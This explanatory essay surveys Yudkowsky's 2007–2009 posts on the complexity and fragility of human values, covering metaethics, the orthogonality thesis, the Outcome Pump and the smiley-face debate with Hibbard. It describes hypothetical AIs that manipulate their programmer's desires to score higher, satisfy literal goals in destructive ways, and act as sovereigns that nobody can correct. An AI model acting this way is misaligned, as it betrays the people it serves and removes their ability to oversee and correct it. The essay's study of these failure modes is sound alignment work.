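# Yudkowsky's case that human values are complex and fragile: the Sequences on metaethics, wishes, categories and Fun Theory

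## The Friendly AI project and the posts of 2007 to 2009

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 conference. Between 2007 and 2009 he published a long series of blog posts that readers came to call the Sequences. Most of them are about how to reason well. In a smaller group about what humans value, he argued that human values are too complex to write down in a few words, and that a very powerful AI with an incomplete copy of them would produce a future with almost nothing good in it.

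In 2007 Yudkowsky was twenty-eight, self-taught, and a research fellow at the institute. He came to ethics because he wanted to build "Friendly AI", his name for a very powerful AI whose goals lead it to do what is good by human standards. He expected the institute to build it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, recalls in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, or something equivalent to it, as the builder. Wei Dai, who argued against the plan as early as 2004, says in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that it aimed for a "sovereign" AI, roughly one that acts in the world on its own judgement instead of carrying out limited tasks.

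The makers of an AI have to decide beforehand what it will aim at, so they can't leave "good" undefined as a philosopher can. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky explains his theory of ethics using the example of an AI whose builder tries to give it the principle "Do what I want". He says he arrived at the theory in much the same way.

### Goals, utilities and paperclips

The argument uses a few terms from decision theory that Yudkowsky explains in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin, but only because it will cure her. If penicillin would kill her, the person would fight to keep it away. Penicillin has instrumental value because the person wants it for what it leads to, while the sister's life has terminal value because the person wants it for its own sake.

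A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number saying how much an agent prefers it. Actions get their scores second-hand. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, multiply the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest total utility, after weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky's example is a trip to buy chocolate. In an illustration with invented numbers, chocolate is worth 10, a wasted trip −2 and staying at home 0, and the shop has chocolate with probability 0.9. Driving there scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, so the agent puts the car keys in its pocket. It then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. Driving now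 scores −2, which is worse than staying at home, so the agent takes the keys out again. The keys lost their instrumental value because the agent's belief about the shop changed, even though its utilities stayed the same.

Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong by confusing utility, which belongs to outcomes, with expected utility, which belongs to actions. His example is a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish at bottom. Given the case of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she still acted on the importance *she* attached to the choice. Although she made the decision in her own head, the outcome she ranked highest was one in which her son lives, and she acted to bring it about. The expected utility formula doesn't restrict what goals are about, so they can be about the world.

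The stock example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose utility function, U, counts only paperclips. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky describes it as choosing whichever action leads to the most paperclips. More intelligence would improve its estimates of P(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*, but would not change U.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

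In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines, and decided to spend his life bringing one about. People objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being good. As he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he dismissed this as denial, arguing that no one could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. At the time he was sure that a superintelligence would also be supremely moral, and the institute began on that assumption. MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that the founders' aim in 2000 was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Muehlhauser's 2013 post dates the Friendly AI premise back to the founding, but Yudkowsky's own recollections fit MIRI's account better.

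By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, every outcome has utility zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any calculation of what to do, and one may act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so somebody should build a superintelligence to find it. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right and there is no ground for complaint.

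The cancelling is sound as arithmetic. If all outcomes have equal utility, then all actions have equal expected utility, so that case can't affect a decision. (This works just as well if everything is worth 100, which Yudkowsky later took as a sign that he had been thinking of utility as a substance that things contain.) The mistake is in the choice of cases. He had assumed that either there is a truth about what one should do that would move any mind that worked it out, or nothing matters at all. He left out a third possibility, that people's lives do matter by the standards people use when they talk about mattering, but no argument would get this across to a machine built without those standards. *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) describes where this omission led him in 1999, when he thought morality might, for all he knew, require human extinction, and saw no virtue in opposing it if so.

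The doubt that eventually undid this view seemed minor at first. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he realized in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if* life is meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably would. Yudkowsky treated this as a small gap in his plan and began designing a fallback morality in case superintelligences didn't derive their own motives from pure logic, which he thought unlikely.

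The patch grew into a design document of some 280 pages, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It rules out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, since such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. Its ideal is a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. The later theme already appears when Yudkowsky briefly summarizes Friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He at once adds that this summary would make sense to his fellow humans but not to a young AI, because people fill in such phrases with mental machinery they already have.

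Even so, he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still meant to start coding as soon as the money came in, as he admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008).

*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how generalising from examples changed Yudkowsky's view of AI. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different processes that both produce intricate, purposeful-looking results. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a third, a physical effect that simply forces a chosen outcome to occur. He saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does so an optimisation process. The word "goal" had misled him, because it suggests an agent who might reconsider, or realise that the programmers meant something else. A physical effect can do neither. He could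 now picture an AI as a model linking actions to outcomes, with a slot that would fit any utility function. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes realizing that an AI project could follow the rules of science, have good intentions, be the best of the available candidates, and still get everyone killed.

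Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of these events, and even of the years. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last of them in 2003, and MIRI dates its own change of direction to about the same time. All the detailed accounts were written in retrospect and draw lessons from the events, so some tidying is likely. The reversal itself did happen, since Yudkowsky already mentions in an email of December 2004 having been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also from 2004, revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. Wei Dai gives Yudkowsky credit for changing his mind at all, but considers the sovereign Friendly AI a second seriously wrong plan, adopted after years lost to the first.

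### The posts and the book

The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. In those years the institute was mainly trying to build a community of people who reason carefully about large risks, which helps explain why arguments about AI appear among posts on cognitive bias. Yudkowsky gives a more personal reason in *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), where he says he wanted to show others a way to conclusions that he had reached partly by luck.

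Yudkowsky laid the groundwork in November 2007. "Thou Art Godshatter", on the evolution of human desires, came out on the 13th, the post on terminal and instrumental values on the 15th, and "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", about a device that grants wishes too literally, on the 24th. The Metaethics sequence, on what moral words mean, took up the summer of 2008. "Magical Categories", on teaching a machine by examples such as smiling faces, followed in August. Yudkowsky waited until September to tell the story of his own change of mind, so that readers would already know his metaethics and could see for themselves what was wrong with the argument of 1997. The Fun Theory sequence, on what would make a very long life worth living, ran from December 2008 to January 2009, and "Value is Fragile" came out on 29 January. He wrote there that its conclusion relied on 75% of his posts on the blog.

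In 2009 the posts moved to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of the blog, and in 2015 MIRI published an edited selection as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Most of the posts on value are in the fifth of its six parts, "Mere Goodness". A reader's summary, *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), describes that part as being about how people can "justify, revise, and naturalize" their values. The autobiographical posts are in the sixth part. The book doesn't follow the order in which the posts were written, and "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", from July 2008, comes directly after the later "Value is Fragile". The book includes only a few of the Fun Theory posts.

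### Why human desires are many

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why Yudkowsky thinks human wants don't all come down to one. If they did, an AI's designer could program in that one want and nothing else.

Natural selection favors genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a gene that an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives. In principle, a creature could care about nothing else. It would still eat, because it would know that starving creatures leave no descendants. People sometimes object that it would starve without a separate desire for food, but they overlook that food would have instrumental value for it. The creature would also ignore sweets that did not improve its fitness and have no interest in sex with contraception.

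Humans are not like that because of how their brains evolved. Brains that learn from reward existed for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. Animals with those early brains could not work out that eating sugar in autumn would build the fat they needed to survive the winter and breed in spring. But they could evolve to find sugar pleasant. The pleasure came straight after the behaviour, so the animal could learn from it, and in the ancestral environment it correlated well enough with reproduction. Rewards for sex, status, alliances, helping siblings and finding things out arose in the same way. When hominids later became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This required only a small modification to an existing brain, while replacing all those rewards with an explicit concept of fitness would have required an enormous one. No human even had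 that concept until the last two centuries or so.

Natural selection had a single criterion, reproductive fitness, but it gave humans what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Once the environment changed, these desires no longer reliably led to reproduction, which is why people use condoms and eat chocolate. People who learn where their desires came from still care about music and their children rather than switching to maximising fitness.

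This is a good argument against one kind of simplicity, because it shows that the historical cause of human desires is not a deeper desire that reflection could uncover. It is weaker as evidence that human values take long to describe, since many different wants might still follow from a few reward mechanisms and a general way of learning. Making that case requires a way to measure the length of a description.

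Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. One line of code can output a million zeros, but a program that outputs a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has to be about as long as the record. In *Complexity of value*, a reference page he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky claims that human values, like the coin flips, have no short program. He quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and doubts that anyone could fit it into a page of code.

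He adds a counting argument to show that few strings can be compressed. There are 256^1000 strings of 1,000 bytes and only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10^24 can shrink by even ten bytes. Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, greatly understates how rare such strings are, because it fits a saving of ten bits. But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't picked at random. The motions of the planets also looked like a long list of separate facts until Newton found a short rule. The argument still puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a one-line formula for the good. Yudkowsky concedes that no single demonstration rules out all such formulas, and that the question can't be finally settled without a worked-out metaethics.

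He also restricts the claim in two ways. First, he sets aside the possibility that a fairly short program might find human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared, because this would take an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. Second, the claim covers only an AI that has to be complete when its makers finish it, not one that goes on consulting people and takes in their values as data.

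### The argument as a chain of claims

Yudkowsky didn't set the argument out in numbered steps. In "Value is Fragile" he says only that some week he may write up "the whole diagram". The reconstruction below names the posts that defend each claim. One can accept some of the claims and reject others. For example, someone who grants the first but thinks human values have a short description should conclude both that paperclip maximisers are possible and that a good AI might be easy to make. These posts defend claim 5 the least. *Creating Friendly AI* adopts it as the cautious assumption, and Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson on the blog, about how abruptly AI might outgrow everything else, is also relevant to it.

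1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and no argument would persuade every possible mind to be good (the Metaethics sequence).
2. "Right" nevertheless means something definite. It refers to standards that humans carry in their brains, so those standards are what a Friendly AI has to get from somewhere (the Metaethics sequence).
3. The standards are many, with no single desire at the root, and their shortest usable description is long ("Thou Art Godshatter", "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes").
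4. A short instruction will therefore leave most of them out, and a machine that learns from examples may generalise in a way that nobody intended ("The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", "Magical Categories").
5. A sufficiently powerful AI brings about whatever its utility function ranks highest, and nobody can correct it afterwards.
6. Some human values, though not all, are such that an optimised future without just that one would be worth almost nothing (the Fun Theory sequence, "Value is Fragile").
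7. So a future shaped by such an AI will contain almost nothing of worth, unless the AI's goals inherit human values reliably and in detail ("Value is Fragile").

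## What "right" means, and why no argument persuades every mind

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Yudkowsky set out his own theory in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), after a long series of preparatory posts.

### How "should" works

In Yudkowsky's account, "should" passes backward from a result to the acts that would bring it about. Suppose a child is tied to a railway track, a train is coming, and a switch would stop the train. If the child should live, someone should flip the switch. If pulling a string flips the switch, someone should pull the string, and if pressing a button pulls the string, someone should press the button. Yudkowsky writes that he never thought to doubt this reasoning, even in the years when he doubted the value of human life.

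Each "why?" leads forward along the chain, from the button to the string, the switch and the living child. If someone then asks why the child should live, one can name a further result, perhaps that the child may become a scientist, but that raises the question of what is good about science. Citing a general rule that all children should live only raises the same question about the rule.

To explain where "should" comes from, Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine for saving a child's life. It searches forward from its possible actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. The second mark is the machine's version of "should", and it means "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks human "should"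 is how a far bigger algorithm of this kind feels to the person running it. Its full meaning would be an enormous sentence about whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. Nobody can write that sentence down, because people can't read their own brains.

Yudkowsky argues that rightness need not be an illusion on this view, because a brain can compute a property that things really have. He imagines a brain that automatically sees every group of objects as having one of five looks, depending on the remainder when the number of objects is divided by five. A group of 17 looks the same as a group of 2, because both leave a remainder of 2. The brain's owner may never have heard of division, and would be wrong to think that some extra substance clings to the objects. But it is still true that the group of 17 has remainder 2 and false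 that it has remainder 3.

The example shows that moral judgements can be true or false once the computation is fixed, but not how to choose the computation. Taking the remainder after division by seven is another computation with an equally real answer, which for 17 is 3.

### The pill that makes killing attractive

Yudkowsky fixes the computation by distinguishing two kinds of function. "Sexy" can be a 2-place function, which needs both a judge and a person to be judged. Fill in one particular judge's taste and the result is a 1-place function, which needs only the person. "Right" could work either way:

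- 2-place: Right(*judge*, *act*)
- 1-place: Right*ₛ*(*act*), where *s* is the standard that the speaker actually has

Yudkowsky says that by "right" he means a 1-place function, whose output depends on the situation, including whether anyone died, and not on who is judging it. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Killing would become right for him if "right" were a 2-place function that also took the judge as an input, but the pill doesn't change the output of the 1-place function. He might well kill people after taking it, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

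The difference matters to someone building an AI. *Morality as Fixed Computation* considers the instruction "Do what I want". Suppose the AI scores 20 for supplying twenty units of something its programmer weakly wants, and 60 for thirty units of something the programmer strongly wants. It can score highest by altering the programmer to want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, very strongly, and then supplying a lot of it. Forbidding it to alter the programmer doesn't work, since even talking to people alters them.

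Yudkowsky compares this AI to a strange calculator. An ordinary calculator, given 2 + 3, computes the sum. The strange one computes the answer to "What will this calculator display when someone presses 2, + and 3?", so whatever it displays is correct. He argues that people are like the ordinary calculator, since they don't think a future is good merely because its inhabitants want what they have.

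Yudkowsky uses the same theory to answer G. E. Moore, the English philosopher who argued that "good" can't mean the same as any natural property. Moore said that, for any such property, it still makes sense to ask whether a thing that has it is good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" are two names for one computation, which nobody can write out. If someone could write out the computation behind each name, the question would become whether A = A. This explains why the question *feels* open, much as people could once wonder whether water was H₂O. The reply won't satisfy a critic who thinks the question would stay open even after someone had written everything out.

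### Arguments nobody has heard yet

Yudkowsky makes room for moral progress within a fixed standard by putting more into the computation than a person's present goals. The computation also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind, and even the standards for what counts as an argument. Present values are then an approximation to the ones the person would reach after hearing everything relevant, so they can be mistaken, as most people now think slave-owners' values were.

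In an exchange with the philosopher Richard Chappell in August 2008, Yudkowsky listed several ways a man called Bob could misjudge what his own morality implies about abortion. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, he may be confused about consciousness, or his religious upbringing may still sway him although he has decided it shouldn't. In each case Bob's stated view differs from what his own standards imply, just as a student's answer can differ from the one that follows from the rules of arithmetic.

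The pill and the argument both change what someone wants, so the theory must distinguish them. Yudkowsky says the person's existing standards do this. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a change in someone's preferences means that the word "should" changed its meaning, or that the person was mistaken either before or after the change. The theory allows both answers, and which is correct depends on details of the computation that nobody knows.

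For an AI, this reasoning leads to *extrapolated volition*, meaning what a person, or humanity, would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky had already proposed it in 2004 as the objective for a Friendly AI. The programmers would have the AI study human beings and work out where their standards lead, rather than write human values down themselves. In the calculator story, the ordinary calculator can't print out its own question, so it wants an AI that will find the question in its circuits and answer it.

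In August 2008 a reader, Roko, said he would extrapolate only people whose outlook was fairly close to his own. Yudkowsky answered that the method had to be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse had used it. Archimedes would surely have thought the differences between Syracuse and Rome were vital, but hardly anyone today can name them. Another commenter asked what "wiser" could mean if morality is only a computation in people's heads. The answer under Yudkowsky's theory is that people today judge Archimedes by standards he might have come to share. This relies on human beings starting out close enough together for their extrapolations to converge.

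### Minds that no argument moves

Yudkowsky never expected this to extend to all minds. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), published a month before his theory of "right", considers every mind one could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of these, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He concludes that for any argument, some possible mind probably rejects it.

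The number of possible minds proves little by itself, because some claims are true of all of them. For example, none can work out for every computer program whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky's second argument is better because it shows how to turn a mind that accepts a given argument into one that doesn't. If a transistor in the first mind puts out +3 volts at the moment of agreement, one could build a copy in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. Such a copy is physically possible. Yudkowsky thinks people resist the conclusion because they picture a ghost inside the machine that reads the code and overrules whatever is unreasonable. An AI has no such ghost, because any judgement it makes about its code is also produced by running code.

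Learning from evidence also needs a starting point. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. A mind with a different prior belief about the barrel can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Removing every prior assumption in the hope of being perfectly fair would leave something no more able to learn than a rock. *Could Anything Be Right?* applies this to ethics, arguing that a mind that began with no idea of morality would have no reason to prefer one method of looking for it over another, or even to start looking.

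One can build a grey man for arithmetic too, so the argument can't show that morality is any less objective than mathematics. In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, one reader described a mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a drink is poisonous, and therefore concludes that it should drink it. Such a mind is possible, but it would soon die. Good arguments about facts may persuade nearly every mind that functions well in the world.

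A paperclip maximiser has a reason to correct false beliefs about poison, because they will lead it to make fewer paperclips. Moral arguments give it no such reason to care about children, because not caring doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) turns the point into a parable. An imaginary species cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles, but none of its members can explain what makes a heap correct. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. An ancient leader declared a heap of 91 correct, but later generations realized it wasn't. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. The reader can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, which rules out 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (103 × 19).

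The pebble-sorters have been getting better at detecting primes, so the relativists among them are wrong to say that opinions about heaps merely drift. Most of the others wrongly expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to make correct heaps, because smarter pebble-sorters have always made better ones. A reader objected under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* that a superintelligent AI would quickly notice the primes. Another replied that the objector could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he now planned to spend his life sorting pebbles.

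Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later gave the general claim its usual name, the *orthogonality thesis*. As he states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a clever mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever.

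The thesis is compatible with objective moral facts. Even if any *fully rational* agent would grasp those facts and act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty this takes and still be just as powerful and superb at planning.

The thesis is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom points out that we can still predict a particular AI's goals, for example from what its designers intend and are able to achieve. Engineers don't pick minds at random from all possible minds. So the argument refutes the view that intelligence produces goodness by itself, but it doesn't show how often a real project would produce a mind indifferent to people, which depends on how the project gives its AI a goal.

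### Chappell's three objections

Many readers couldn't tell what sort of theory this was. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011), said that metaethics was his specialty and that he still couldn't figure it out. The most popular answer was Chappell's, which was that "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like happiness and freedom. The word has this meaning *because* the speaker desires X, Y and Z (or would on reflection), but its meaning doesn't refer to those desires.

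"Right" would then be a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every imagined situation. If Chappell had a serial killer's desires, murder would still be wrong, but he would speak a slightly different language in which his sentence "Murder is right" would be true.

Chappell thought this better than simply equating "right" with "what I want", and then gave three objections.

1. People can disagree about the most basic moral questions. On this theory, two people with different fundamental values are only talking past each other.
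2. People could know without any investigation that their own fundamental values are right, since those values fix what the word means. Nobody seems to be infallible in this way.
3. An objective account of morality shouldn't let preferences fix the meaning of "right" in the first place.

The replies in lukeprog's thread deal best with everyday cases. The commenter komponisto answered the second objection by saying that people have poor insight into themselves and can be mistaken about what their fundamental values are. Matt_Simpson added that the same uncertainty allows people to disagree. In orthonormal's view, humans share evolved ways of judging moral questions even when their opinions clash, so they have something to argue about. Wei Dai thought Chappell had left out the computation, whose output people can disagree about and be wrong about because nobody can work through all its implications.

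Chappell accepted that this allowed for more error, but called it a difference of degree. If two people know every fact and have followed every argument to the end but still differ over abortion, he thinks they disagree, while Yudkowsky's theory implies that they don't. Chappell also objected that the theory lets people be certain their fundamental values are right, *whatever* those values turn out to be. He never claimed that people know what those values are.

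Yudkowsky accepts the first consequence for paperclip maximisers. He says that a machine that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils do not disagree, because they are just different processes with different results. He warns against treating a fellow human this way. He thinks that even a psychopath may share enough with other people to argue with, if a fully informed psychopath would take a pill to be cured. That is a hope about human psychology, and it could be false for some pairs of people.

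The two sides had little common ground on the third objection. Komponisto said that Chappell was asking for something impossible, because information about morality exists only in minds. Chappell replied that in that case one should be an error theorist. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) describes this as the view that moral properties aren't real, so any claim that appeals to them is in error. The commenter cousin_it was content with an AI that correctly followed his values, whether or not they were "right" by some further criterion. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't show that the further criterion is meaningless, and Wei Dai, who had defended the theory on other points, admitted that he could and did question whether extrapolated volition was on the right track.

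In February 2011 Wei Dai raised another problem. Yudkowsky identifies "right" with the morality a person would reach after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent that process is coherent. If it isn't coherent, and the result depends on the order in which the person hears the arguments, then "right" would refer to nothing, although torturing a child would surely still be wrong. Wei Dai agreed that a better definition of extrapolation might rescue the general approach. Until someone supplies one, the theory depends on an untested guess about how human minds would develop.

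### Is it moral realism?

*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* (2022), by the blogger omnizoid, attacks the LessWrong community for rejecting moral realism, which it defines as the claim that some moral facts hold regardless of anyone's attitude to them. It argues that when one dinosaur tore out another's throat, the agony was bad, though nobody existed to think so, and that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved.

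These examples count less against Yudkowsky than they seem to. His 1-place function applies even to events in the age of the dinosaurs, and it gives the same result for torture if everyone's opinion changes. He and omnizoid disagree about the paperclip maximiser. A realist can say that it is missing a fact about what matters. Yudkowsky thinks it may know every fact, including which acts humans call right, and simply has a different goal.

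Readers have disagreed since 2008 about whether to call this view realism. That year, Ord and another reader, Allan Crossman, told Yudkowsky that most people would call it relativism. Yudkowsky described it as "real and objective, just not universal". A defender later compared "right" with "water", arguing that English speakers settle what the word "water" means, but sentences about water aren't about English speakers. A critic replied that by this standard there are also objective facts about what one particular man finds funny.

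Both are correct, because "mind-independent" can mean two things. On Yudkowsky's view, changing people's attitudes would not make murder right. But human attitudes are the only reason the word "right" refers to this function and not the paperclip maximiser's. The maximiser could make the same claim about its own standard, so this view will not satisfy anyone who wants realism to rule that out.

For someone about to build a powerful AI, whether Yudkowsky's theory is wrong would matter more than what it is called. In 2011 Muehlhauser called for many more people to work on metaethics in case the theory was mistaken. Yudkowsky replied that he had already more or less resolved these confusions, and that only some readers had understood his write-up. Wei Dai recently called this overconfident. He thinks it is a bad plan for anyone to try to solve such problems by a deadline and build the answers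 into an AI, especially while most professional philosophers think the answers are wrong.

The history of extrapolated volition somewhat supports this warning. One version would settle conflicts between people's values through a kind of parliament. This would give extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, a flaw that went unnoticed for many years before Yudkowsky added a description of it to his reference page in 2023.

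## Why a goal is hard to state and hard to teach

If nobody can write out the computation that "right" names, the builder of an AI needs another way to give it a safe goal. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 against relying on a simpler goal that seems safe to pursue, and in 2008 against relying on examples to teach the AI what is right. Language models have since given people reason to reconsider both arguments.

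### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother trapped inside. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If they set it to require heads and flip a coin, they get heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails.

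The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others, by giving each outcome *o* its own probability of a reset, *r*(*o*). Time keeps resetting until an outcome survives, so the chance of ending up with *o* is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of surviving:

P′(*o*) ∝ P(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*))

With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails by odds of 99 to 1.

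The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of their mother, has the scanners match it to her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Suppose, for example, that a fire crew would carry her 50 metres away with probability 1 in 100, while an explosion would throw her 200 metres with probability 1 in a million. If the 200-metre outcome is a million times as likely to avoid a reset, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

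The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which someone presses it almost certainly resets. A burning beam crushes and kills the user before they can reach it. This outcome also satisfies the setting, because the button is never pressed.

The user might try forbidding outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area. The mother could then fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. A longer wish could also rule out crumbling the walls until the building has no boundaries, or waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to bring out her body. But the user can only forbid outcomes they have thought of. If people think of blowing up a building with their mother inside at all, they reject the plan because they foresee that she would die, not because they have a stored rule against it. Writing down each such rejection would turn the wish into a table of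 verdicts on every possible course of events.

Requiring that she survive would be a better patch, because it names something the user wants. But the user also wants her unburned, and would rather a firefighter walked her out than a giant purple monster seized her. They would accept the family dog's death to save her, though they'd prefer to avoid it. They may not know whether they would sacrifice a convicted murderer's life, or every copy of a Bach fugue. Nobody can predict which of these values will matter for the route the pump takes, so Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", though a device that already had that morality wouldn't need a wish.

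How far this holds depends on how strongly the pump favors some outcomes over others. If the explosion were only 100 times as likely as the rescue to survive a reset, the rescue would still be the more likely outcome by 100 to 1. A weaker pump would therefore avoid freak outcomes, though not common bad ones such as a fall from a window. Yudkowsky allows for this by exempting genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

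### Hibbard's proposal

A machine might learn a goal that nobody can state. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

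In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, said Yudkowsky was contradicting himself, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. He added that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning for one particular kind of network, when it is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means.

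In his message to Yudkowsky that June, Hibbard also complained that the criticism was out of date. In his 2004 version, the machine would never stop learning what humans and their happiness look like, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce that learning. A separate process would learn how to act, using the happiness recognised this way as its reward. Hibbard thought this safer than a fixed definition because the world keeps changing.

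Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is easy. A program can distinguish any two different images by finding a pixel that differs. It still has to classify each image as a smile or not, and the images alone don't determine the answer. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular face because he knows what he wants the AI to do. Yudkowsky thought that under the 2004 version, the AI might mass-produce whatever it classed as programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happiness.

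### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky supports this by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept of "smile" either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled example eliminates half of the remaining concepts, which lowers the exponent 2^65,536 by one, so even a billion examples hardly change it. For any image the machine hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining concepts include it, because each concept that does has a counterpart that differs only on that image.

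A learner that gave equal weight to every generalisation that fits its examples would therefore have no basis for classifying a new image. Real learners rely on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one such generalisation over another.

Suppose the training data labels three smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The AI later becomes superintelligent and meets a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. Of these new cases, one concept that fits the training data covers only the fourth smile, and another also covers the molecular faces. How the AI generalises determines which concept it learns, even if its makers want the other one.

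Yudkowsky also tells a story about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 100 photographs and correctly sorted another 100 that the researchers had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. He says he never found an original source, and the story may not be true. Even if it isn't, success on one set of examples doesn't guarantee success on examples from a different source.

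Some cases depend on moral considerations that played no part in labelling the training data. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't learn from them whether to end life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

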